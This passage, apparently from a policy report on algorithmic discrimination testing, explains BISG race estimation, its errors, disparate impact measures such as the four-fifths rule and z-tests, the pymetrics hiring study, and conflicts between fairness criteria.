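The second line can see race data, but the bank usually has none for car loans. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to record and report race. Black and colleagues note that other lenders may collect race data but must then test for discrimination. Few collect it, since regulators have accepted an estimate instead.

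The estimate usually comes from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that health researchers developed to study racial gaps in care. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

P(race given surname and place) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(place given race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The tester calculates the product on the right for each racial group, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

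Take an applicant whose surname belongs to Black people 30% of the time and white people 70% of the time, ignoring other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all white Americans. The products are:

- Black: 0.30 × 0.0002 = 0.00006
- White: 0.70 × 0.00005 = 0.000035

The total is 0.000095, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.00006 ÷ 0.000095, or about 63%.

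With the 2010 census counts of adults that the CFPB used, this neighbourhood would have about 5,500 Black and 7,900 white adults, making it 41% Black. The answer is higher than both this figure and the 30% for the surname because just 15% of the country's Black and white adults are Black. The surname and the neighbourhood each suggest that the applicant is likelier than average to be Black, and combining them raises the probability further. A tester who mistakenly multiplied by the neighbourhood's racial mix, instead of by P(place given race), would count the country's white majority twice and get 23%.

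The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the agency did this. Staff cleaned up each surname and looked it up in a census list of 151,671 names, each held by at least 100 people. For a double-barrelled name such as Smith-Jones, they tried Smith first, then Jones. They matched the address to a census block group, a small area within a city or county, or to a ZIP code if the address was imprecise. Then they applied the formula for six groups: Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American, and multiracial. In the paper's state-level example, 22% of Americans named Smith are Black, but a Smith in California has only a 17% chance of being Black, because relatively few Black Americans live there.

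The formula assumes that, among people of one race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is not quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) proposes a correction that uses state voter files, which show how common each surname is in each place.

The CFPB didn't require lenders to use the method, but its paper came with the software code, and according to Black and colleagues it tacitly gave many companies a way to test. The method had already been part of the basis for a $98 million settlement between federal agencies and Ally Financial, a large car lender, over racial bias in its lending.

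### How often the estimate is wrong

The CFPB checked BISG on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where applicants had reported their race. It began with 216,798 applications and dropped 26,363, about 12%, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the list omits many minority surnames because they are rare, so dropping unmatched names probably removes too many minority applicants. BISG ranked applicants well in the remaining 190,435 applications. For a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one non-Black applicant, it gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time.

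The method was much less good at identifying individuals with any confidence. The last column below shows how many of the people who reported each race had at least an 80% probability of belonging to it. (The shares are calculated from the CFPB's counts.)

| Group | Applicants who reported it | Number BISG implied | Share of reporters scoring 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 88% |
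| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 39% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 73% |
| Multiracial | 741 | about 2,600 | 0% |
| Native American | 248 | 431 | under 1% |

Black applicants are harder to identify than Hispanic or Asian ones because many Black and white Americans have the same surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery. The method also overestimated the number of Black applicants by 20%. The CFPB thought this was probably because the census covers the whole population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. The same problem can arise wherever a company's applicants differ from their neighbours.

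The errors follow a pattern, which makes them more troublesome than random ones. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (2023), Greenwald, Howell and colleagues studied small-business loans and found that BISG tends to miss Black borrowers who are better educated or live in richer, whiter areas, and tends to label non-Black people as Black in poorer areas with more Black residents. Among government pandemic loans for which borrowers had stated their race, BISG's errors about who was Black outnumbered its correct identifications of Black borrowers by more than two to one.

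### From probabilities to approval rates

To calculate approval rates for each group, the testers have to turn the probabilities into groups. One way is to give each applicant a race label. The applicant with a 63% probability of being Black would be labeled Black under a rule that picks the most likely race, but not under one that requires a probability of at least 80%.

Labelling people by their most likely race puts some of them in the wrong group, which tends to shrink the measured gap between groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared these labels with the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported, using a version of BISG that also takes account of first names. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters were classed as white. Suppose these voters applied to a lender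 that approved 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Counting only Black and white voters, the group labelled Black would be 23% white and have an approval rate of 44.5%, while the group labelled white would be 11% Black and have an approval rate of 57.8%. The tester would report a gap of 13 percentage points when the real gap was 20.

Another way is to split each applicant between groups, so that the person with a 63% probability counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a white one. This seems to reflect the uncertainty better, but it tends to hide gaps. Suppose 100 applicants have the surname and address in the earlier example, 63 of them Black and 37 white, and the same lender approves about 47 of them (25 Black and 22 white). Weighting credits 63% of every approval to Black applicants and 37% to white ones, so both groups have an approval rate of 47% and the gap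 within this set of people disappears. As *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains, the standard methods implicitly assume that race has no connection with the outcome among people with the same name and address, although a test for discrimination is meant to find out whether it does.

A third method, regression, compares sets of applicants who have different probabilities. With the same invented lender, applicants who each have a 10% chance of being Black get approved 58% of the time, and those with a 63% chance get approved 47% of the time. A straight line through these points gives the lender's true approval rates, 60% for applicants who aren't Black and 40% for Black applicants. The CFPB said only that it used the probabilities directly in its analysis, which an outside researcher took to mean this kind of regression. The line is correct only if name and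 address affect approval only through race. If the lender also turns down more people of every race in poor neighbourhoods, and those neighbourhoods have more Black residents, the line will be too steep and overstate the gap.

BISG can make a disparity look too small or too large. Greenwald and colleagues took small-business loan applications from Lendio, an online marketplace, and estimated each applicant's race both from a LinkedIn photograph and by BISG. The gap in approval rates between non-Black and Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points by photograph and 1.3 by BISG. Photographs are not perfect, but in the pandemic loan data they matched borrowers' stated race far better than BISG did. Studies of mortgages, however, have found that BISG exaggerated gaps. FI Magazine's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015) describes internal documents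 in which CFPB officials repeatedly acknowledged that their method might overestimate disparities in car lending.

Statisticians have proposed better methods. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) estimates race from surnames without using neighbourhood, which can distort the comparison, and adjusts the starting probabilities for income. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, the typical error in the adverse impact ratio (here, the Black approval rate divided by the white one) was 2.2 percentage points, against 10.6 with ordinary BISG weighting. The larger error is enough to move a lender across the four-fifths line. All three researchers work at Stratyfy, a New York company, so an independent test on other lenders' data would be useful.

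A bank that also offers mortgages could make a simpler check. It knows the race of its mortgage applicants, so it could run BISG on them and see which way its estimates are off. The check would be rough because car loan applicants are different people, but it would show whether the method is badly wrong.

### The disparate impact test and the memo

Once the second line has estimated race, it runs the model on a set of applications and compares each group's results, usually approval rates or average scores. It checks whether the gap is too large to be due to chance and large enough to matter in practice. Regulators never specified a measure or a cutoff, and one engineer and former regulator doubted that any two institutions tested in exactly the same way.

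Whether a model passes can depend on which bank tests it. One lawyer's bank compares the gap between the default rates its model predicts for Black and white borrowers with the gap in its past records, and considers the risk low if the new gap is no larger. A model that reproduced a large historical gap would therefore pass. Another lawyer's bank often skips the statistical test for models that use ordinary credit data, partly because it isn't sure what it would change if it found a disparity. So a bank with a fair lending team may not have measured a particular model's effects.

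If the car loan model shows a disparity, the second line would normally look for a less discriminatory alternative, most often by removing one input at a time and retraining. If the bank still wants to launch the original, someone prepares a justification, which may be a memo, a report or a set of slides. One interviewee who had worked as both a lawyer and a vendor listed its usual contents:

- a description of the model and a list of its inputs
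- how well the model performs
- the results of the discrimination tests
- whether the search found any workable alternatives
- if it did, why the bank didn't adopt them

This document is more demanding than the assessment Colorado's 2024 law required, which could leave out the alternatives. But it is written for a bank examiner, who keeps it confidential, so a customer who is refused a loan will never see it.

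The fair lending team only advises. Executives on the business side can accept the legal risk and launch the model anyway, and several interviewees said that this was within the rules. Some described their work as mainly building a defence for a decision that others had already made, and one said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search for alternatives. A memo written for that purpose can still be useful outside the bank, because it records what the bank knew about the disparity and when, and an examiner can question the bank's reasons.

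### Groups that go untested

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance, or against people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. But one engineer said that lenders mostly test for race and sex discrimination, and that they were "not very interested" in working out how to test for the other kinds because regulators seemed satisfied.

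Missing data explains some of this. The CFPB estimated sex from first names, using Social Security records of baby names, but no similar method exists for religion. Disability, which the Fair Housing Act covers for mortgages, is also very hard to estimate. But banks normally collect a date of birth, so they could test for age discrimination more accurately than they test for race discrimination.

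Even for race, BISG covers some groups poorly. It assigned 238 of the 248 Native American applicants in the CFPB's check less than a 10% probability of being Native American, so a lender could discriminate severely against Native Americans without BISG showing much of a gap. The Asian and Pacific Islander category combines people from very different communities, so a high approval rate for one can hide a low rate for another. A sensible assessment rule would require the company to list the groups it could not test, since readers may otherwise assume those groups faced no disparity.

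### What hiring, housing and insurance could copy

Any company outside banking can use much of this procedure. It can rate its models by how much they affect people, have someone justify each input, give the testing to staff who didn't build the model, and record the results and the alternatives.

Employers have an advantage over lenders because they can ask applicants to state their race voluntarily. An employer can store the answers separately, where recruiters and model builders can't see them, and would need BISG only for applicants who didn't answer, if at all. Separating builders from testers would also suit hiring, since Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. Where nobody has asked applicants their race, BISG can provide estimates. LinkedIn has explored using it to measure bias among its members. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias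 Measurement in the U.S* (2024) cites reports that BISG works less well for younger people, possibly because the census surname data is old, which is a drawback for a tool that screens applicants for their first job.

Employers would find the review of inputs harder to copy. A lender has a fairly clear outcome to predict, whether the borrower repays, so a reviewer can ask if an input has a sensible connection to it. An employer first has to choose what to predict, and that choice can determine whether an input looks acceptable. Commuting distance, for example, has an obvious connection to how long people stay in a job but not to how well they do it.

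Hiring and rental tools also tend to come from outside developers. A large bank can build its own model and employ people to test it. A landlord who buys a tenant-screening score can usually do neither, so the testing would fall to the developer, as MacCarthy proposed. The developer would then need the names and addresses of its customers' applicants, or better data. Lending has a milder version of this problem, because the fair lending laws apply to institutions that give credit but don't directly cover companies that sell credit scores.

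Banks also have examiners who inspect them routinely, whereas the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. A hiring firm could therefore copy every document in a fair lending programme and still have no outside examiner who regularly reads them.

The banks' method is already spreading to insurance. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and a New York regulator's circular both contemplate using estimated race. Like lenders, insurers have customers' names and addresses but usually not their race. But insurers often set prices by area, which can lead BISG to exaggerate a gap.

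Xin and colleagues showed this with the North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. By the voters' own reported race, Black people faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white people. Mislabelling alone would have shrunk the measured gap to $1.71. But using the estimated labels directly gave a gap of $3.42, because both the errors and the premiums varied with a ZIP code's racial make-up and income. Adjusting for age, sex, and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment still left the estimated gap about 30% too high ($2.27 instead of $1.74). An insurer could therefore face an accusation based partly on measurement error, and a regulator who knew about the error might dismiss a real gap.

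## Measuring a disparity

After grouping applicants by race, a tester decides whether the gap between the groups is large enough to worry about. Lenders check both the size of the gap and whether chance could have produced it, but the best-known versions of these checks come from US employment law.

### The adverse impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer's algorithm selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants for a job. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually the one with the highest rate. Here the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which calls for scrutiny under the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8.

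The rule dates from 1978, when the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Justice and Labor Departments replaced their differing advice on hiring tests with joint Uniform Guidelines. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, the MIT computer scientist Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim, the legal scholar who wanted courts to prohibit “classification bias”, explain why employers cared so much about the rule. The agencies required an employer to show that a test was valid only if the test had an adverse impact, and showing this took a complicated and expensive study.

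The agencies called the rule a rule of thumb for deciding where to look for discrimination. They did not mean it to settle whether an employer had discriminated, and they excluded individual complaints from it. The guidelines also had exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap could count if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one might not count if it was based on only a few people. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that these exceptions hedge the rule "to the point of meaninglessness".

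The Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that the four-fifths rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and several federal appeals courts have since declined to treat it as the legal test. A ratio below 0.8 can be enough for a plaintiff to meet the first step of the three-step test, but judges have rejected such ratios when the samples were small, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear the employer.

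The rule may not remain in effect. In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList, a small HR news site, has since reported in *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* that the commissioners approved the change 2–1 on 8 December and left liability for disparate impact under Title VII in place. A plaintiff could still sue over job A, since that right comes from the statute.

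### Could luck explain the gap?

Even if an algorithm gives two groups the same chance, one group will usually do a little better in any particular batch of applicants. The usual check for this is the pooled two-sample z-test, which divides the gap in selection rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In job A, the employer selected 102 of 200 people, so p is 0.51. The denominator is 0.0707, the gap between the two selection rates is 0.18, and z is about 2.55.

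Testers normally call a gap statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, as it is for Job A. If the two groups had the same chance, a gap large enough to meet this threshold, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time.

If only half as many people had applied, and the algorithm had selected 30 of 50 white applicants and 21 of 50 Black applicants, the selection rates and the ratio of 0.70 would be the same, but z would fall to 1.80. A tester who requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of 1.96 would flag the job with 200 applicants and pass the one with 100, even if both used the same algorithm. Passing would mean only that there were too few applicants to rule out chance.

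Raghavan and Kim make the same point with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one from 100 applicants of each sex and the other from ten. Both firms have a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated an adverse impact on men. Raghavan and Kim rightly say that the gap is more meaningful at the larger firm, but z is only 1.63 there, so a court that required 1.96 would dismiss the claims against both firms.

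With very large samples, the two checks can disagree in the opposite direction, because even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If an algorithm selects 50% of a million white applicants and 49.8% of a million Black applicants, z is about 2.8, which is significant, but the ratio of the selection rates is 0.996. Almost nobody would call that gap discrimination. Chance is rarely a good explanation for a gap in a data set that large, so it is more useful to look at the gap's size.

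The name for that is practical significance, and the adverse impact ratio is only one way to judge it. Raghavan and Kim compare two employers:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very selective employer | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 |
| Unselective employer | 90% | 73% | 17 points | 0.81 |

The four-fifths rule flags the first employer, which is selective, and passes the second, which is not. But the gap in hiring rates amounts to five fewer hires per 1,000 Black applicants at the first employer and 170 fewer at the second. Comparing rejection rates instead would reverse the result, because the second employer rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white ones, while the first rejects the two groups at nearly the same rate. In a z-test, the second employer's gap would reach 1.96 with about 40 applicants from each group,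 while the first's would need more than 5,000.

The ratio is still useful because it is easy to calculate and understand, and it agrees reasonably well with common sense for jobs that take a moderate share of applicants. A report that gave the two selection rates and the number of applicants in each group, rather than only "0.81, pass", would let readers calculate the ratio, the gap and z for themselves.

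### Comparing scores

Many algorithms produce a score, and a person or another program decides later what to do with it. To compare scores, testers can use the standardized mean difference:

standardized mean difference = (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. Testers normally combine the spread of the two groups into one figure. If white applicants average 60 on a hiring test, Black applicants average 55, and the standard deviation is 10, the standardized mean difference is 0.5. Dividing by the spread lets a tester compare the gap on a test marked out of 100 with the gap in credit scores, which run into the hundreds. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small,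 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels have no legal standing.

The measure has a real advantage over the ratio, which depends on where the employer puts the pass mark. If the scores in this example follow a bell curve, three pass marks give three quite different ratios:

| Pass mark | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 90% | 79% | 0.87 |
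| 60 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 73 | 10% | 4% | 0.37 |

An employer could set the pass mark at 47, satisfy the four-fifths rule, and then interview people in order of score until it filled the job. The few people it interviewed would mostly be those who would have passed at 73. Raghavan and Kim warn that an early screen can pass a test of selection rates while its rankings favour one group, and that later decisions may rely on those rankings. A tester who knows the employer ranks people should therefore look at the scores, or at who gets an interview.

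The standardized mean difference compares averages, but two groups with the same average can still differ at the top of the scale, where a selective employer chooses candidates. Testers need to know how the deployer will use the score before they can pick the right measure, and a developer that sells to hundreds of deployers may not know.

### Pooling jobs together

Suppose the employer from job A also uses the algorithm for job B, where it selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 55 of 100 Black applicants. Someone who tests each job finds a problem in job A. Someone who adds the jobs together finds none:

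| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio (lower rate ÷ higher rate) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.55 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 97 of 200 | 0.88 | 1.30 |

The 1978 guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, because the results for job B do not help the Black applicants whom the algorithm rejected for job A.

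Pooling can also create a gap where no job has one. Suppose job C selects 80% of applicants and job D selects 20%, regardless of race. If 150 white applicants apply to C and 50 to D, while 50 Black applicants apply to C and 150 to D, the pooled rates are 65% and 35%, a ratio of 0.54. A tester can avoid this error by comparing the two groups' rates within each job and then adding up the gaps. This doesn't help with jobs A and B, because gaps in opposite directions still cancel.

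### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first study from outside the industry to use real hiring decisions to show how much pooling matters. Its data came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, and covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. About half the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion, and more than half were in North America.

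Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and trust. One tests how much risk they will take by having them pump up balloons that may burst. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already hold the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1. The company normally recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, which on average is 58.2% of applicants. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, so an employer would be unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

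The researchers got the data on unusual terms. A written agreement gave their university access until 31 December 2025. The company could review a draft for 30 days and require the researchers to delete confidential information, but it could not veto or edit the findings. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problem and have the paper record its efforts. The researchers could not pass the data on and had to destroy their copy when the agreement ended, so an outsider who wants to check the calculations would need a new agreement with the company.

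The researchers first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics's own staff had done in an earlier paper that found nothing to prompt scrutiny under US law. They got a similar result, with the algorithms recommending 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90.

That result passes the four-fifths rule but still shows a disparity. The paper's figures imply about 155,000 applications from Black people and 640,000 from white people, which would make z about 41, too large for chance to explain the gap. Black applicants received roughly 9,000 fewer recommendations than they would have at the rate for white applicants. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reasons for it and on whether 0.8 is the right threshold for a company handling millions of applications.

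The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They flagged a position if a group's selection rate was below 80% of the most successful group's rate and z was at least 1.96.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
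|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.9% |

After correction, 10.62% of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, a larger share because flagged positions tended to attract many applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models at the flagged positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

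Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary of the study by its researchers, says that such tools "increase racial bias", but the study doesn't compare them with human recruiters or any other method. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper contains no causal evidence. The summary also explains the pooled result with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel. If many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants, many would have been flagged as adverse to white applicants, but the published counts show only four. Pooling seems mostly to have hidden large gaps in a minority of positions among small gaps in many others.

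#### The correction for many tests

The drop from 136 flagged positions to 82 comes from a correction for testing many models at once. If all 772 positions treated Black and white applicants alike, about 5% of them, or 39, would still have a z of at least 1.96 in either direction by chance. Some of those would also have a ratio below 0.8, especially where few people had applied.

The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. The correction uses each position's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups really had equal chances. The tester sorts the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest and sets a stricter cutoff for those nearer the top of the list. With 772 tests, the cutoff is 0.05 × 1/772, or about 0.006%, for the first position and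 0.05 × 100/772, or about 0.65%, for the hundredth. The tester then finds the last position whose p-value is at or below its cutoff, and flags that position and every one above it.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of chance. The researchers compared each group with whichever of the four groups did best at that position, and sometimes a group does best only by luck. There were also only 555 models, so many positions shared a model and the tests weren't independent.

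Bommasani and colleagues put the corrected figures first but think the uncorrected ones may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can pick out the employers with the worst numbers. For a single employer, I think the uncorrected figure is the better one. A rejected applicant who sues over one position has one test to run, and it would be odd for the strength of that evidence to depend on how many other companies bought software from the same vendor. The correction belongs in a survey of a whole market, where the aim is to estimate how common adverse impact is.

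#### The missing race data

Only 40.2% of applicants had stated their race, and 62.35% had not placed themselves in any of the four groups in the table. The researchers didn't try to estimate the race of the rest, and they couldn't have used BISG because they had no names. For Black applicants, the test excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions for lack of data, so the 10.62% is a share of the remaining 772.

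The researchers expect that this made them undercount, since some of the positions they couldn't test must also have an adverse impact. Their counts of positions and people are surely too low, but the percentage may not be. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and those that allowed it may have been more careful than the others or may have hired for different jobs. There is also no way to tell whether applicants who skipped the question did better or worse in the games than those who answered.

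Fewer than half of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, and London was the most common city. US law would not cover many of these positions, so the study is better read as a measurement by American standards than as a count of potential Title VII claims. The researchers also couldn't see which applicants the employers hired or whether the models had picked out good workers, and a flagged position might have a lawful justification.

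#### People rejected everywhere

The study mainly aimed to find out what happens when many employers rely on one vendor, which the researchers call an algorithmic monoculture. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If four positions each rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four. The researchers made this comparison more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than independence would predict, however many positions that was.

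Pymetrics reuses a person's game results if they apply within 330 days for another job that uses its screening, so one poor performance can count against them at several employers. In 42 cases, positions at different companies shared the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues contrasted this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. Differences in applicants' quality may explain some of the contrast. The economists designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ, and weak candidates tend to be rejected everywhere even if each employer judges separately. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

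The researchers simulated running 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply to a few similar jobs. When the researchers simulated that, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An adverse impact ratio can't reveal this kind of harm, because it is calculated for one position at a time, and the people whom several employers reject may not belong to any one protected group.

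### What happens when developers aim for the ratio

Gaps appeared in use even though the pymetrics models had been tested. The company aims to remove bias from each model before release, and outside researchers it had paid found that the seven models they inspected were built under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim's article, published two years before the study, gives a plausible reason for the gaps. As with the commuting model, the gap depends on who applies. A developer testing before release has to guess who that will be, and the applicants can change within a few years.

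Their broader objection is to how developers use the rule. A court looks back at the selection rates of real applicants to decide whether the employer has something to explain. Developers use the same ratio as a goal. They set the training software to find the most accurate model whose ratio doesn't fall below 0.8, or they remove inputs and rebuild until the model passes. They can do this without learning why the groups' results differed.

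It also gives a company reason to choose test data that will produce a favorable result. A developer worried about one group's selection rate could add well-qualified members of that group to the test data. One worried about statistical significance could test fewer people, as in the smaller version of job A, where the same 18-point gap was no longer significant. Some tools have no obvious pool of applicants to test on. If a program searches a networking site and recommends ten people to a recruiter, the comparison group could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone qualified, and the company can try all three and choose the one with the most favorable result.

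As Raghavan and Kim acknowledge, comparing selection rates has a strong advantage. It ignores past records of who was a good employee, so it can show a gap that the company has to explain even if biased managers wrote those records. Such records are often in doubt, so I think this advantage is reason enough to keep the test, as long as nobody mistakes passing it for fairness.

### Why fairness measures conflict

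A model that recommends people at random will normally pass any test of selection rates, even though it is useless. To find out whether a model works, and works equally well for everyone, a tester has to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. There are two common ways to do this. One is to check for equal error rates, meaning that the model wrongly rejects the same share of good workers in each group and wrongly selects the same share of poor ones. The other is to check calibration, meaning that people with the same score or recommendation have the same chance of success whatever their group.

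All of these sound like things a fair model should have. Usually it can't have them all. Suppose 300 white and 300 Black people apply for a job, and 180 of the white applicants and 120 of the Black applicants would do it well. (The numbers are invented, and in reality such a gap could come from unequal schooling or from biased ratings of performance.) The table compares three models, with the figure for white applicants before the one for Black applicants:

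| | Calibrated model | Model with equal selection rates | Model with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 67% / 33% | 67% / 67% | 56% / 44% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Good workers wrongly rejected | 11% / 33% | 11% / 17% | 20% / 20% |
| Poor workers wrongly selected | 33% / 11% | 33% / 56% | 20% / 20% |
| Selected applicants who do well | 80% / 80% | 80% / 50% | 86% / 73% |

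The calibrated model's recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, since 80% of the people it selects from each group do well. But it is three times as likely to reject a good Black worker as a good white worker. The second model equalizes selection rates by also selecting half of the Black applicants the first model rejected. Most of them do badly, so its recommendations are less reliable for Black applicants. The third model makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups, but it narrowly fails the four-fifths rule.

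The conflict comes from the different success rates in the two groups, 60% and 40%. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Raghavan had earlier proved that a model can be calibrated and have equal error rates only if the groups succeed at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly. Even a perfect model would select 180 white and 120 Black applicants here, giving a selection-rate ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

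A compliance test based on selection rates measures only one side of this conflict, at least as a starting point. If a model selects the same share of white and Black applicants, the test can't show that the model is accurate for the white applicants and close to guesswork for the Black ones. Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep the test and add three others before release, for overall accuracy, accuracy within each group, and calibration within each group. They would also have developers document what they chose to predict and where the data came from, and they don't think passing should give a company any immunity from a later lawsuit.

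These extra tests are easiest before release, because the developer has past cases with known outcomes. Once the model is in use, the employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how those it rejected would have performed. In the interview with Smith, Bana advised employers to let a few randomly chosen applicants past the screen regardless of their scores and see how they do. This would take some extra interviews, but it is about the only way to learn whether the algorithm is turning away people who could do the job.

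## Justifying a disparity and searching for a fairer model

A large gap between groups establishes only the first step of the three-step test. The lender or employer may be able to justify the gap, and the tester still has to look for a fairer model.

### What counts as a business justification

In employment, the practice has to be job-related, and Duke Power lost *Griggs* because it had never studied its tests. The employer in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the 1975 case that added the third step, did study its tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. An algorithm that accurately predicts supervisors' ratings has the same weakness, since it is only as job-related as the ratings.

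Credit law borrowed its test from employment law, but lenders have to justify their policies on narrower grounds. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, explain that a lender has to show a relationship between its policy and creditworthiness. In a 1980 case about an oil company that used ZIP codes to decide on credit, a federal court in Georgia wanted proof that a criterion made the lender's system "more predictive than it would be otherwise". The plaintiff lost for lack of data on whom the ZIP codes excluded.

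It is less clear whether profit can justify a disparity. A 1994 policy statement by federal regulators allowed lenders to cite profitability if the need was "manifest" and not "speculative", but some lawyers argue that only the borrower's likelihood of repaying matters. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) supports the stricter view, saying that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason for a disparity. In 2008 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to let a mortgage lender blame "market forces" for the higher prices its Black customers paid. No court has yet applied these rulings to prices set by an algorithm.

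Suppose a lender uses a very accurate and profitable model to predict which borrowers won't compare lenders, and charges them two points more. If these borrowers are disproportionately Black, the model's accuracy is no defence under the stricter view, because it predicts who will accept a high price, not who will repay.

Some lenders accept weak justifications for a disparity. In the interviews by Black and colleagues, practitioners described firms that projected the profit they would lose without the disparity, or pointed out that the practice was standard in the industry. One engineer's example was that Black applicants might have lower credit scores because lenders had observed more defaults among Black borrowers. That is a reason to use credit scores, but it doesn't show that the model predicts equally well for both groups, or that the lender needs a gap as large as the one it has.

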